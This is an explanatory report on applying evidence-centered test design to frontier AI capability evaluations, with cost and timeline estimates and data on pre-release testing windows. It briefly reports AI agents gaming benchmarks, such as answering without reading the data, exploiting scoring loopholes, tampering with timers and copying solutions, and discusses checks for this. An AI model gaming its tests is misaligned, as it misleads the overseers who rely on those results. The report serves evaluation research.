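# Whether full evidence-centered design is practical at the pace of frontier AI model releases

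## What is evidence-centered design, and why consider it for testing AI capability levels?

Evidence-centered design (ECD) is a method of building tests that comes from educational measurement and is usually used for school examinations and professional licensing. Test designers start from the claim they want to make about a test-taker, work out what evidence would support it, and only then write tasks that could produce that evidence. They also write down the reasoning that links each step to the next. AI developers and government safety institutes have a related problem, because they must determine whether a new model has reached a defined level of ability, often in only days or weeks.

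### Capability levels and release decisions

A capability level is one step on an ordered scale of AI ability. The developer describes each step in words and ties a safety decision to it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI companies, explains how this works in the companies' safety frameworks. Developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training build and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They then test models for those capabilities and use the findings to help decide what to do next.

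OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has two capability levels. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. A "Critical" capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent. If a model reaches a level, its developer may have to add safeguards, limit access or postpone the release. A wrong test result can therefore lead a developer to hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one to the public.

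Testing AI capability levels requires converting numerical test results into levels described in words. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, sets out a procedure in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* for turning raw evaluation data into capability assessments that map onto risk levels. But the raw data can be misleading. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmark scores reflect incidental features of the test environment as well as the ability being tested. Agents can excel on a test without having the ability, or fail for incidental reasons despite having it. ECD is a candidate because its inventors built it to support inferences from a limited performance to a claim about what someone can do.

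### Where the method comes from

Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond developed evidence-centered design (ECD) in the 1990s at Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the Graduate Record Examinations. Zieky (2014), who was developing tests at ETS when the method was introduced, describes it in *An introduction to the use of evidence-centered design in test development* and names two intellectual influences on it.

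Evidence-centered design draws on Samuel Messick's work on validity. Messick defined validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. A release decision is one such action, so by this definition a capability test could measure something quite accurately and still be invalid as grounds for a release. According to Shute's *The Essence of ECD*, Messick also held that the nature of the ability being tested should guide the choice of tasks and the scoring rules. Many test-writers instead start from tasks that are easy to score.

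Evidence-centered design also draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 described the parts of an everyday argument. Mislevy and Riconscente (2005), in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, illustrate those parts with a court case. The data is a witness's testimony that he saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after the theft of a red car. The claim is that the defendant stole the car. The warrant is the general reasoning that connects the data to the claim, in this case that someone who steals a car is likely to drive it away. An alternative explanation is that a friend had lent her a different red car that day. The warrant needs backing from research or experience, and the alternative explanation may also have evidence to support it.

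Zieky summarizes the scheme as "If (X), then (Y) because (Z)". If an aspiring firefighter drags a 200-pound dummy 45 feet through a smoke-filled hallway within a time limit (X), then she has some of the strength and speed the job requires (Y), because the task copies important physical parts of the job under realistic conditions (Z). The warrant here is short because the task looks so much like the work. An IQ test is at the other extreme, since it isn't obvious why repeating a string of random numbers would show anything about intelligence. The less directly a task relates to the claim, the more justification the warrant needs.

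Results on AI tests often have more than one plausible explanation. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes AI agents that worked on data-analysis tasks and answered most of the questions correctly before opening any files. When the researchers removed the evidence behind an answer, the agents often detected this but kept the answer, and they still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. They scored 41% on a stricter measure that also checked whether answers responded properly when the evidence was removed or reversed. The ordinary benchmark score does not distinguish an agent that can analyse data from one that can often get the answer without the data.

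### Five layers, worked through on one claim

ECD divides test-building into five groups of activities, called layers. Mislevy and Haertel's *Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing* describes each layer's role and what it produces, roughly as follows.

| Layer | What the designers do | What they have on paper afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Domain analysis | Study the field of work and how people do it well | A description of concepts, tools, situations and marks of good work |
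| Domain modeling | Lay out the argument in plain words | Argument diagrams or narratives; design patterns (reusable outlines of an argument about one ability) |
| Assessment framework | Turn the argument into specifications | The proficiency, evidence, task and assembly models |
| Implementation | Write the tasks, build and pilot the scoring | Finished tasks, scoring rules or code, pilot data |
| Delivery | Give the test, score it, report | Recorded responses, scores, the report to users |

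The layers are ordered by logic more than by time. Designers move back and forth between them, and may return to an early layer after a failure in a late one. Changes cost less in the first two layers because no one has paid for tasks yet.

To see what the work involves, suppose a developer's framework requires stronger security before release once *the model completes, without help, research-engineering work that takes a skilled engineer three days*. This capability level and the details and numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

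In domain analysis, the designers find out what research engineers do by interviewing some of them, reading project logs, and asking how senior engineers tell good work from poor. The designers don't have to be research engineers themselves, but they must know how to get this information from people who are. They might identify four common kinds of job: reproducing a published result, speeding up a training run, finding out why a run fails, and building a new measurement tool.

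Domain modeling turns this material into an argument. Zieky checks a claim by asking whether one can imagine evidence that would settle it under ideal conditions. The three-day claim fails at first because nearly every word in it is vague, so the designers define its terms. "Unaided" will mean that no person sends the model anything after the opening brief. A "skilled engineer" is a working professional who has not seen the code before. "Three days" is 24 working hours, taken as the median time of several such engineers on the same task; their measured performance is the human baseline. "Completes" will mean succeeding on more than half of such tasks. A threshold of 80% would also be reasonable and would change which models reach the level, so it is better to debate the threshold before the results are in.

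The data will be the model's work on tasks of this length. The warrant is that the tasks come from real engineering, that engineers have timed them, and that the model works with the tools an engineer would have. The designers also list rival explanations for the results. A success might come from a solution in the training data or a loophole in the scoring program. A failure might come from a broken tool or from weak elicitation, meaning that the prompts, tools, compute and tuning did not bring out the model's best performance. The Frontier Model Forum says valid findings depend on proper elicitation, consistent protocols and appropriate baselines, among other things. ECD can account for these factors because its data include the test-taker's actions, the features of the situation, and any background that would change how a response is interpreted. Elicitation is part of the situation, and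 what the model saw in training is part of the background.

At this stage, Zieky also recommends mocking up the final score report. For a release committee, the report might be a single page with boxes for "reached", "not reached" and at least one other outcome.

### The four models

The assessment framework is where the argument becomes a set of specifications, and designers write four of them.

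The proficiency model (in education, often the student model) lists the abilities to measure and describes how they relate. For the three-day claim, it could have one reported variable, autonomy in research engineering, that depends on four others: planning the work, writing and debugging code, running and reading experiments, and recovering from one's own mistakes. The model may include abilities that the final report leaves out. The choice of structure also affects what a score means. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges AI evaluators to state their theory of capability, notes that classical test theory reports average performance, while cognitive diagnosis models estimate mastery of skills the researcher has specified. The two results are not directly comparable, even when both are named for the same ability.

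In the evidence model, evidence rules turn a piece of work into scores, and a statistical model turns those scores into an estimate of proficiency. Shute explains this with tennis. An observer marks a player's forehand on three indicators, for a maximum of 6 points. A score of 3 counts as "medium" under the cut-scores. That rating goes into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, and changes the estimates of her stroke and of her tennis as a whole. Footwork has more weight in the network than stroke, because experts regard good footwork as a precondition for a good stroke. The weights rely partly on expert judgement, which someone has to build into the model, where others can inspect it.

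A task model describes a family of tasks. *Positioning Generative Artificial Intelligence in STEM Assessment* (2026), which applies ECD to students' use of AI, calls it a template from which designers make specific tasks by filling in the variables. For the family "speed up a training run", the fixed features are a working code base, a written brief, a set computing budget and a target that a program can check. The kind of model being trained, the hardware, the size of the code base and the quality of its documentation may vary. Testing under varied conditions gives better support for a claim about ability. Shute gives the example of Rafael Nadal, whose record is far better on clay than on grass, so a test on clay alone would overrate him. A test on tidy, well-documented code might overrate an AI model in the same way.

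One task from this family could read: double the speed of a training run for a small language model on eight processors, while keeping the final error within 1% of the original. If three engineers have needed 21, 24 and 30 hours, the median puts it at three days. The scoring rule gives 1 point if all four of these conditions hold, and otherwise 0:

- the run is at least twice as fast when an evaluator repeats it on a clean machine;
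- the final error stays within the 1% limit;
- the log shows no human message after the brief;
- the log shows no tampering with the timer and no copying of a published solution.

Each condition is based on part of the argument. The first two specify what "completes" means, the third specifies what "unaided" means, and the last guards against two of the rival explanations.

The assembly model specifies how many tasks of each kind the test needs and how precise the result must be. This deserves its own document because the number of tasks can change the conclusion even when the success rate is the same. Suppose an AI model has a true success rate *p* on three-day tasks, and the designers start by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the tasks are independent, then after *s* successes in *n* tasks, the designers' belief about *p* follows a Beta(*s* + 1, *n* − *s*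 + 1) distribution. With 14 successes in 20, the probability that *p* exceeds one half is about 96%. With 7 in 10, it is about 89%, so a committee that wants 95% confidence could accept only the first result.

By the same calculation, 6 or fewer successes in 20 tasks leave less than a 5% chance that *p* is above one half. A result from 7 to 13 doesn't settle the question either way, so the mock report needs its third box, "undetermined", and a rule for what the developer does in that case. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, which is generous. If the test takes five tasks from each of the four kinds of job, and one trick solves all five speed-up tasks, those five successes are little more evidence than one.

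### From paper to a test result

In the implementation layer, the designers write the remaining tasks, set up the computing environments, time the engineers, and try the scoring programs on an earlier model. They can write tasks faster with a task shell, a fixed sentence with blanks: "Make [training run] on [hardware] faster by [factor] while keeping the error within [limit]." Zieky warns that small changes within one shell can produce large differences in difficulty, so a new version of a three-day task may need new timings. If the timings cost too much, the designers may have to go back and weaken the claim, perhaps so that it covers only one-day tasks.

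Delivery consists of four processes: selecting a task, presenting it and recording the response, scoring the response, and adding the score to the evidence already collected. Scoring reverses the designers' path from claim to evidence to task. The evaluators start with the finished code, apply the four conditions and the probability calculation, and end at the claim. If a committee member asks why 14 successes mean that the level has been reached, the answer should be in the documents.

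### What counts as full ECD

In this report, "full" ECD means that the designers have carried out and documented all five layers and the links between them. That is stricter than common usage. Zieky describes ECD as "a family of practices" and recalls arguments at ETS about what developers had to do before they could say they were using it. He prescribes no format for claims or evidence models, and he thinks that slavishly following parts a project does not need wastes time. Shute similarly writes that ECD "is not a checklist". The founders also left room for adaptation. In *A Brief Introduction to Evidence-Centered Design*, Mislevy, Almond and Lukas (2003) wanted a test's purpose to drive the design decisions and expected those decisions to reflect constraints and resources. So a team that counts right answers instead of fitting a Bayesian network can still have done full ECD, but not if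 it never recorded why its tasks bear on the claim, however good those tasks are.

Some of Zieky's colleagues complained that they were wasting time documenting what "everybody knows", and critics called ECD new words for old work. Mislevy and Haertel grant that the words are new and much of the work is not, but argue that the framework gives designers a deeper understanding of what they are doing. The complaint seems weaker for AI than for schools, because test developers have long experience of measuring reading, while nobody has much experience of measuring whether a machine can do three days of engineering alone. Zieky says ECD helps most with new constructs in unfamiliar domains, and least when a team is producing more versions of an established test. Capability testing starts with new constructs, but could become more like producing versions of an established test as evaluators test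 model after model against the same level. ECD would not make a test valid by itself, so evaluators would still need outside checks, such as expert review of the tasks and a comparison of scores with performance elsewhere.

As of October 2026, no published frontier capability evaluation appears to document all five layers, though companies may keep fuller records in private. Some parts are public, including threat models, human baselines, elicitation protocols and methods for converting scores into levels. *ECBD* (2024) adapts ECD to language-model benchmarks, and *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) applies it to the prompts that make a language model grade essays, but neither tests whether a new model has reached a capability level. Without a complete published example, any estimate of the time and money full ECD would take for a frontier model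 has to start from educational testing and the parts AI evaluators have already built.

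## How much labour and expert time does full evidence-centered design take?

The largest publicly documented use of ECD is probably the redesign of the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take to earn college credit. The College Board, the nonprofit that owns the programme, began with the sciences in 2006 and by 2009 was revising 13 exams. Brennan (2010) reviewed the project in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design and the Advanced Placement Program®* while it was still in progress. His review, a few news reports and some grant records give a fairly good idea of how long the redesign took and who worked on it, but contain much less about its cost.

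### The Advanced Placement redesign

In May 2006 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded the College Board $1.8 million to help redesign its AP courses and exams in biology, chemistry, environmental science and physics, with a separate committee for each subject. Cavanagh (2006), in *With NSF Grant, AP Science Tests Set for Redesign*, reported that the College Board expected to finish by the summer of 2007. Robelen (2012), in *Researchers to Study Revised AP Science With NSF Grant*, reported that the new biology course reached schools in the autumn of 2012, with chemistry a year behind it and physics due in 2014–15. The College Board gives AP exams in May, so on that schedule students would first have taken the redesigned biology exam about seven years after the grant and the physics exam about nine years after it.

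The redesign didn't necessarily run five years late. Cavanagh's report doesn't mention ECD, and the 2007 date may have covered only the committees' part of the work. Some of the seven years was probably spent waiting, because schools change their courses once a year and teachers need the new material well before then.

The delay to the U.S. History exam is easier to explain. Education Week's *Changes Ahead for AP Biology* (2011) reported that in early 2011, teachers who had reviewed the draft framework wanted a clearer line between required and optional content. The College Board was making those revisions and planned to start the new course in 2013–14. It later postponed the start to autumn 2014, and Education Week (2012) linked the delay to history professors' comments on a draft. The changes were to the early layers, so they probably cost little money, but they still took a year. An AI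 evaluator who sends a draft argument to outside biologists can expect to wait too, though for much less time.

The science redesign drew on subject experts, specialists in teaching, university faculty and high-school AP teachers, according to Successful STEM Education, a website on science education. According to Brennan, domain analysis gave each subject a prioritized list of content and skills. Domain modeling then produced the claims, the evidence for each claim, and descriptions of what students at each achievement level can do. The writers focused on scores of 3, 4 and 5, which colleges use to award credit, and picked example claims and evidence typical of each score. AI developers have a similar job when they describe their capability levels.

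Brennan mentions two major difficulties. The subject experts were new to ECD and had a steep learning curve, and they had trouble deciding how specific a claim should be. For example, "the student understands heredity" is too broad for a biology committee to write tasks from. But if the committee writes claims as narrow as predicting the offspring of one particular cross, the course will need hundreds of them, each with its own evidence. A committee may discover that its claims are too broad or too narrow only when it tries to write the tasks, and then it has to redo the claims. Every article in the special issue stressed this kind of iteration. Hendrickson, who co-wrote one of the articles, proposed some shortcuts with colleagues in 2013.

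Finishing the design for one subject didn't settle the design for the next, either. Brennan notes that ECD did not take the same form in every exam, and that the documents sometimes differed between disciplines. A safety institute that has worked out its argument for cyberattacks would probably still have design work to do for biology.

Brennan thinks the AP project went beyond full ECD in some ways and fell short of it in others. The College Board also had to produce teaching materials and train teachers, which an AI evaluator doesn't. But it had fixed many features of the exams in advance: they would last about three hours, report scores from 1 to 5, and take 40–60% of the points from written answers, which usually had a single marker. Brennan suspects these constraints affected the evidence model more than most other parts of ECD. He considers that model central to a full implementation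 and expects it to need rather extensive pilot studies. The project's seven years therefore include a good deal of work that AI evaluators could skip, but may understate the work that full ECD requires on scoring.

### What the redesign cost

Neither Brennan nor Zieky gives a figure in hours or money, so any estimate has to come from the grants. The 2006 grant comes to $450,000 for each of the four sciences. Assuming an hour of expert time cost $100 with overheads, that would buy 4,500 hours, or a little over two years of one person's work. The total per subject was probably higher, because the College Board presumably paid for some of the redesign on top of the NSF's contribution.

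Checking the work cost extra. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists $198,442 for a study of how faithfully the science teams followed ECD when they wrote the exam questions. The researcher planned to review the specifications and the draft biology and chemistry questions, examine pilot data, interview staff at ETS and the College Board, and study students as they worked through the questions. Robelen describes a later NSF grant of $2.6 million for a four-year study of how the revised biology and chemistry courses affected students at 40 high schools. This grant was larger than the amount the NSF had given for the redesign of all four sciences. The College Board also received $5.2 million over four years to create AP Computer Science Principles, but that covered an entire new course, so it is only a rough guide to scale.

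None of these figures isolates the cost of ECD. The College Board wanted new exams anyway and would have paid committees and question-writers under any method. To find out what ECD adds, Brennan suggested a "bake-off" in which one team builds at least two forms of a test with ECD and another builds the same test in the traditional way. Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist, had proposed a similar experiment in 1971. Brennan knew of no testing programme that had tried it, and thought it would probably be impractical for a programme as complex as AP. He therefore wrote that ECD's supporters still had to provide evidence that it is cost-effective and that ordinary testing programmes have the staff to manage its complexity.

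CADRE's *Application of Evidence-centered Design to States Large-scale Science Assessment* describes a project that set out to evaluate how efficient ECD is for developing a state science test. The project began with six organisations, including the test publisher Pearson and Minnesota's education department. Snow, Haertel and colleagues (2010), in *Leveraging Evidence-Centered Design In Large-Scale And Formative Assessment Practices*, wrote that large testing programmes had not yet taken full advantage of newer design tools, partly because of cost, logistics and operational demands. This suggests that the expense put off organisations with far more time than AI evaluators have, although it isn't a measurement.

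### Learning the method

No project budget shows the full cost of training. Zieky recalls that ETS test developers needed several years of experience before they were comfortable with ECD. They were sceptical at first, and some resented having to learn an esoteric vocabulary and change practices that had worked well for them. The outside committees of subject experts also regarded ECD's procedures as "overkill". Having to do the extra work immediately for benefits that came later made this worse.

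Zieky reports that each project gave the staff practice with claims, evidence models and task models, which made the next project easier. The staff also learned that test designers and task writers need to work together, because working one after the other had led to false starts and unnecessary rework. Zieky advises newcomers to take one test through the whole process before trying several, to give staff hands-on training, and to schedule extra time because some attempts will fail.

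This is one man's recollection of one organisation, and it's hard to know how much of it applies to AI evaluation. AI evaluators may learn faster because they have fewer settled habits to give up. But ETS employed the inventors of the method and a large staff of professional test developers, and still took years to learn it. A team that first tries full ECD on a model due for release next month would have to do all of that learning when it has little time to spare.

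### Threat models, tasks and scoring

For a frontier model, much of domain analysis and domain modeling is threat modelling. Experts work out, step by step, how someone could cause serious harm and at which steps a model's help would matter. For a biological weapon, they might conclude that instructions are easy to find and that the hard part is getting a living culture to grow as intended. The test should then focus on laboratory troubleshooting, because a quiz on published facts would add little. A few days of a virologist's time at this stage could save months of writing the wrong tasks.

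Few experts can do this work, and ECD needs them to help build the threat model, write or review tasks, judge borderline results, and provide human baselines. An engineer who has helped write a task can't be timed on it, because she already knows the answer. A field with 50 suitable specialists can fairly quickly run out of people who haven't worked on the tasks. In school testing, by contrast, students took more than 2.7 million AP exams in 2008, according to Brennan, so the College Board had plenty of people to try new questions on.

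Scoring also takes more expert time than it appears to. Brennan calls defensible scoring rules the historical nemesis of many innovative kinds of test, and AI evaluators have had a similar problem. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents' performance dropped substantially when it was scored holistically instead of by algorithm. A program can check in seconds whether code passes a set of tests, but a senior engineer has to read the code to judge whether it is acceptable. She can only do that once the model has produced something, which is when time is shortest.

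### Human baselines

The human baseline is probably the largest single expense for any claim about long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. A 50% time horizon of two hours means, roughly, that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a knowledgeable person two hours. The measure depends on knowing how long each task takes people, so METR used skilled human workers to estimate the times for 170 software and research tasks, many of which are short.

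In January 2026 METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Timing one successful person on each of the other 26 would take at least 208 hours of work (26 × 8), and timing three people on each would take at least 624. The real numbers would be higher, because eight hours is the minimum length for these tasks and some people fail.

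Failed attempts cost money but don't produce a usable completion time. METR left them out of its early estimates because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. This is reasonable, but it can make tasks look shorter than they are. If an engineer makes a real effort at a task for 30 hours and gives up, the task takes her more than 30 hours, but an average of only the successful attempts leaves her out.

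Using estimated times may not matter much for a general trend, but it can matter a lot for a capability level. The invented three-day claim is partly a claim about how long the tasks take humans, so if the designers guessed that time, a committee could be looking at success on two-day tasks. ECD allows estimates but requires the designers to write down where the number came from and how wrong it could be, so that the committee can decide whether to rely on it.

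The extra tasks made METR's estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. METR still calls the intervals very wide and wants more long tasks.

The three-day claim shows how quickly the hours of labour grow. Suppose the designers want 20 tasks and three successful engineers on each, at about 24 working hours per attempt. That comes to 1,440 hours. If one attempt in four fails after taking as long, the designers need 80 attempts to get 60 successes, and the total rises to 1,920 hours, nearly a year's work for one engineer. Eight engineers could do it in six weeks if each made ten attempts. They would all have to be new to the code, so each engineer's ten tasks couldn't share a code base.

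A stricter threshold needs more tasks. Under the same assumptions as the earlier 20-task calculation, after *n* successes in *n* tasks the probability that the true success rate exceeds a threshold *t* is 1 − *t*^(*n* + 1). For 95% confidence, a model needs 4 straight successes for a threshold of 50%, 13 for 80%, and 298 for 99%. With three 24-hour baselines per task, 298 tasks would take about 21,500 hours even if every baseline attempt succeeded. METR similarly explains that it does not report a 99% time horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, and very short ones that are harder to design and to baseline reliably.

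A threshold can also be vague about the human comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many capability thresholds mention expert-level work without specifying whether the expert may use AI. If the designers of the three-day test can't find out which is meant, they might have to time two groups of engineers, one with AI tools and one without. That would raise the cost of the largest item in the budget, perhaps by half or more. The developer could prevent this expense by adding a sentence to its framework that specifies the comparison.

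### Scarce materials and slow trials

Sometimes the material for a task costs more than the labour. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, head of the AI testing company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Canal says his team would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities on the exploit market to build the benchmark responsibly. Information about a single vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

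The request makes sense under ECD because a model can't have read about an unpublished vulnerability in training. But at these prices, 20 of them would cost between $1 million and $2 million, not including the cost of building a test around them. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet instead. This would be much cheaper, but the evaluators wouldn't know how many vulnerabilities there were or how hard they were to find. If the model found nothing, it might lack the skill, or it might have searched well-written software. Evaluators could also plant flaws in private software for far less, but they would then need evidence that planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones.

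Claims about helping people are slow to test for a different reason, which is that the most direct evidence comes from the people themselves. To test whether a model would let novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, researchers can run a randomized trial, assigning novices by chance to work with or without the model and comparing the results. Hong and colleagues ran such a trial in biology with 153 novices from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. The trial took about three months and publication roughly six more, not counting the time to plan the trial and find participants. By the time it was published, METR was reporting on Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than any the novices could have used.

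Researchers can't remove this delay just by working harder. The 2026 guidelines recommend pinning the model version, because an update halfway through would make the result hard to interpret, but the pinned model gets older as the trial runs. The guidelines cite interviews with 16 people who had run such trials, who described problems including rapidly changing models, users whose starting level keeps shifting, and large differences in how well people use AI. Trial organisers also have to watch for members of the control group who quietly use AI.

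A stricter significance threshold would make the trials larger. The guidelines set the threshold for new causal claims at 0.005, while many fields use 0.05. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a given effect needs about 70% more participants at the stricter threshold, so a trial that needed 153 people would need about 260. The stricter threshold makes sense when a false result could shape safety policy, but it requires more laboratory space, more supervisors and probably more months.

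Some of the six months between the end of the Hong trial and its publication could be avoided, because a developer could publish an interim result sooner or give it privately to whoever is making the decision. The three months of lab work are much harder to shorten, because the cells need time to grow.

### An estimate for one capability level

The figure below is a rough estimate, not a measurement, of the labour and expert time full ECD would take for the three-day claim. It assumes a final test of 20 tasks, enough experts who are free when needed, and a team that already knows ECD.

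Domain analysis might take two designers two weeks, plus two-hour interviews with 12 engineers, or 184 hours. For domain modeling, six experts could spend three days on the threat model and the argument, and two designers could spend two weeks writing them up, or 304 hours. The assessment framework might take two designers and a measurement specialist three weeks, or 360 hours.

The designers would then need more than 20 tasks, because some will turn out to be broken or too easy. Writing 30 tasks and their scoring programs would take 1,200 hours, at 40 hours per task. The designers should pilot the tasks on an earlier model before paying engineers to spend three days on each. With three runs per task and two hours to read each log, the pilot would take 180 hours. The baselines take 1,920 hours, as before. When the new model arrives, two engineers might each spend two hours on each of its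 20 attempts, and the report might take another 40 hours, for a total of 120 hours at this stage.

The sum is 4,268 hours, or a little over two person-years. At $100 an hour, that is about $430,000, which is close to the 2006 grant for each AP science subject. The match is a coincidence, but it makes the estimate seem more plausible. A cybersecurity test with 20 purchased vulnerabilities would cost several times as much.

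The first three layers, which produce the documents specific to ECD, take about a fifth of the hours. Nearly three quarters go on writing tasks and timing people, which any careful test of a three-day claim would need. If the design work took twice as long as assumed, which the AP experience makes quite plausible, it would still be only a third of the total. So the objection that full ECD takes too much labour applies mostly to gathering good evidence on long tasks. Evaluators can avoid that work by making a weaker claim, with or without ECD.

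The schedule is harder to adjust than the budget. With five engineers writing tasks and eight doing baselines, the work before the new model arrives would take about 22 weeks if the stages ran one after another. Some stages could overlap. For example, interviews could continue while the designers draft the argument, and engineers could start on the finished tasks while others are still in the pilot. But hiring more engineers wouldn't help much during the first two months, when a small group has to agree on what the test should show.

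Every figure in the table's hours column is an estimate. The last column gives recorded figures for comparable work, with a note where a figure is only a quoted price or a calendar date.

| Step | Kind of expert | Estimated hours | Figure on record for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain analysis | Test designers, research engineers | 184 | AP sciences: $1.8 million grant for four subjects |
| Domain modeling, with threat modelling | Test designers, security specialists, senior engineers | 304 | AP U.S. History: one-year delay amid comments on a draft |
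| Assessment framework | Test designers, measurement specialist | 360 | None |
| Writing 30 tasks and their scoring programs | Engineers | 1,200 | Cybersecurity: $50,000–$100,000 for one unpublished vulnerability (quoted price) |
| Pilot on an earlier model | Engineers who read the logs | 180 | ETS piloted new AP science exams in 2009–10 (calendar time) |
| Human baselines for 20 tasks | Engineers new to the code | 1,920 | METR: measured human times for 5 of 31 tasks of eight hours or more |
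| Delivery, expert scoring and report | Engineers, test designers | 120 | None |
| All steps | | 4,268 | AP Biology: about seven years from grant to first new exam (calendar time) |
| Randomized trial, if the claim is about helping novices | Novices, laboratory supervisors, statisticians | Not included | Hong and colleagues: 153 novices over about three months, published six months later (calendar time) |

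## How long do evaluators have before a frontier model is released?

In cases published by developers and evaluators since early 2025, outside evaluators had between three working days and about three weeks with a new model before its release. That is far less than the 22 weeks of preparation estimated above, but evaluators can prepare without the new model. The evaluation window, which runs from an evaluator's first access to a model until the evaluator's findings are due, only has to cover the last 120 hours of scoring and reporting, plus the time the model takes to do the tasks. Even that is tight, because just reading the model's attempts would take two engineers a full working week.

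### Documented windows

Developers often leave the length of outside testing out of their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the more open ones, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the model for three working days, and that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one week each for biology and cybersecurity. Evaluators sometimes publish dates too. METR gave a day-by-day account of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and reported that it received GPT-4.5 a week before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

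miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected further figures from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for that list. miclchen spot-checked it and asks readers to check the originals, so the three rows that rely on it are less certain than the rest. The weekday counts below include the first and last day and ignore public holidays.

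| Date | Model | Evaluator | Documented time | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | One week | 5 | METR |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks (10 July to 1 August) | 17 | miclchen |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most | Charnock and colleagues |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks (4 November to a draft on 14 November) | 9 | METR |
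| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | Eight days (from 13 November) | 6 | miclchen |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | Three working days | 3 | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | 5 | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Access from 24 January, no formal assessment | Not stated | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Eight days (2 to 9 April) | 6 | miclchen |
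| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated | Not stated | METR (2026) |

It's hard to tell from these figures whether windows are getting shorter, because the evaluators did different kinds of work and many developers publish no figure. Short windows aren't new. According to miclchen's list, METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. But OpenAI's outside red-teamers, who probe a model for weaknesses, worked on GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch that year, according to the same list. In July 2026 some testers told Axios they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

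Little has been published about how long evaluators have had with models since June 2026. METR listed what OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final version of the model and its raw reasoning text, but gave no dates. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, in partnership with Anthropic, dated 22 September 2026.

### Access time and working time

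Evaluators can have much less time for testing than their period of access suggests, as in METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On 4 November 2025 OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint, a saved version of a model that is still in training. The next day METR got a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR received a second checkpoint on 7 November and answers to its most critical questions on 10 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its evaluations again.

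METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. METR collected all the results in the report after the bug notice, except for some it labels as coming from the early checkpoint. The draft therefore rested on at most three days of usable runs of the final model, though METR could have added more before it published on 19 November. METR used the earlier days to read through failed runs by an earlier checkpoint, and found seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the model's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

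People also count the same window differently. miclchen quotes OpenAI's system card as giving 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, while METR called it three weeks. For GPT-5, METR had 17 weekdays up to its preliminary results but 20 full weekdays before the release. Neither way of counting shows how many days evaluators will have with the version the developer intends to release, which a test designer needs to know.

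### What uses up the window

Evaluators often can't run the model as fast as they would like. According to Axios, they frequently share with other testers a single access point that limits how much text they can send and receive. METR checked 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating and allowed up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, although the benefit was modest beyond 5 million. If every run had used 5 million, METR would have needed about 1.9 billion tokens. That would take about 32 hours under a hypothetical limit of 1 million tokens a minute, and more than 13 days under a limit of 100,000, which is longer than METR had before its draft was due.

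Deeper access can save some of this time. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators who can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model thinks each next token is, can estimate some results directly instead of sampling many answers. Other kinds of access take time to use. For example, an evaluator who is allowed to retrain the model has to collect special data and do the training.

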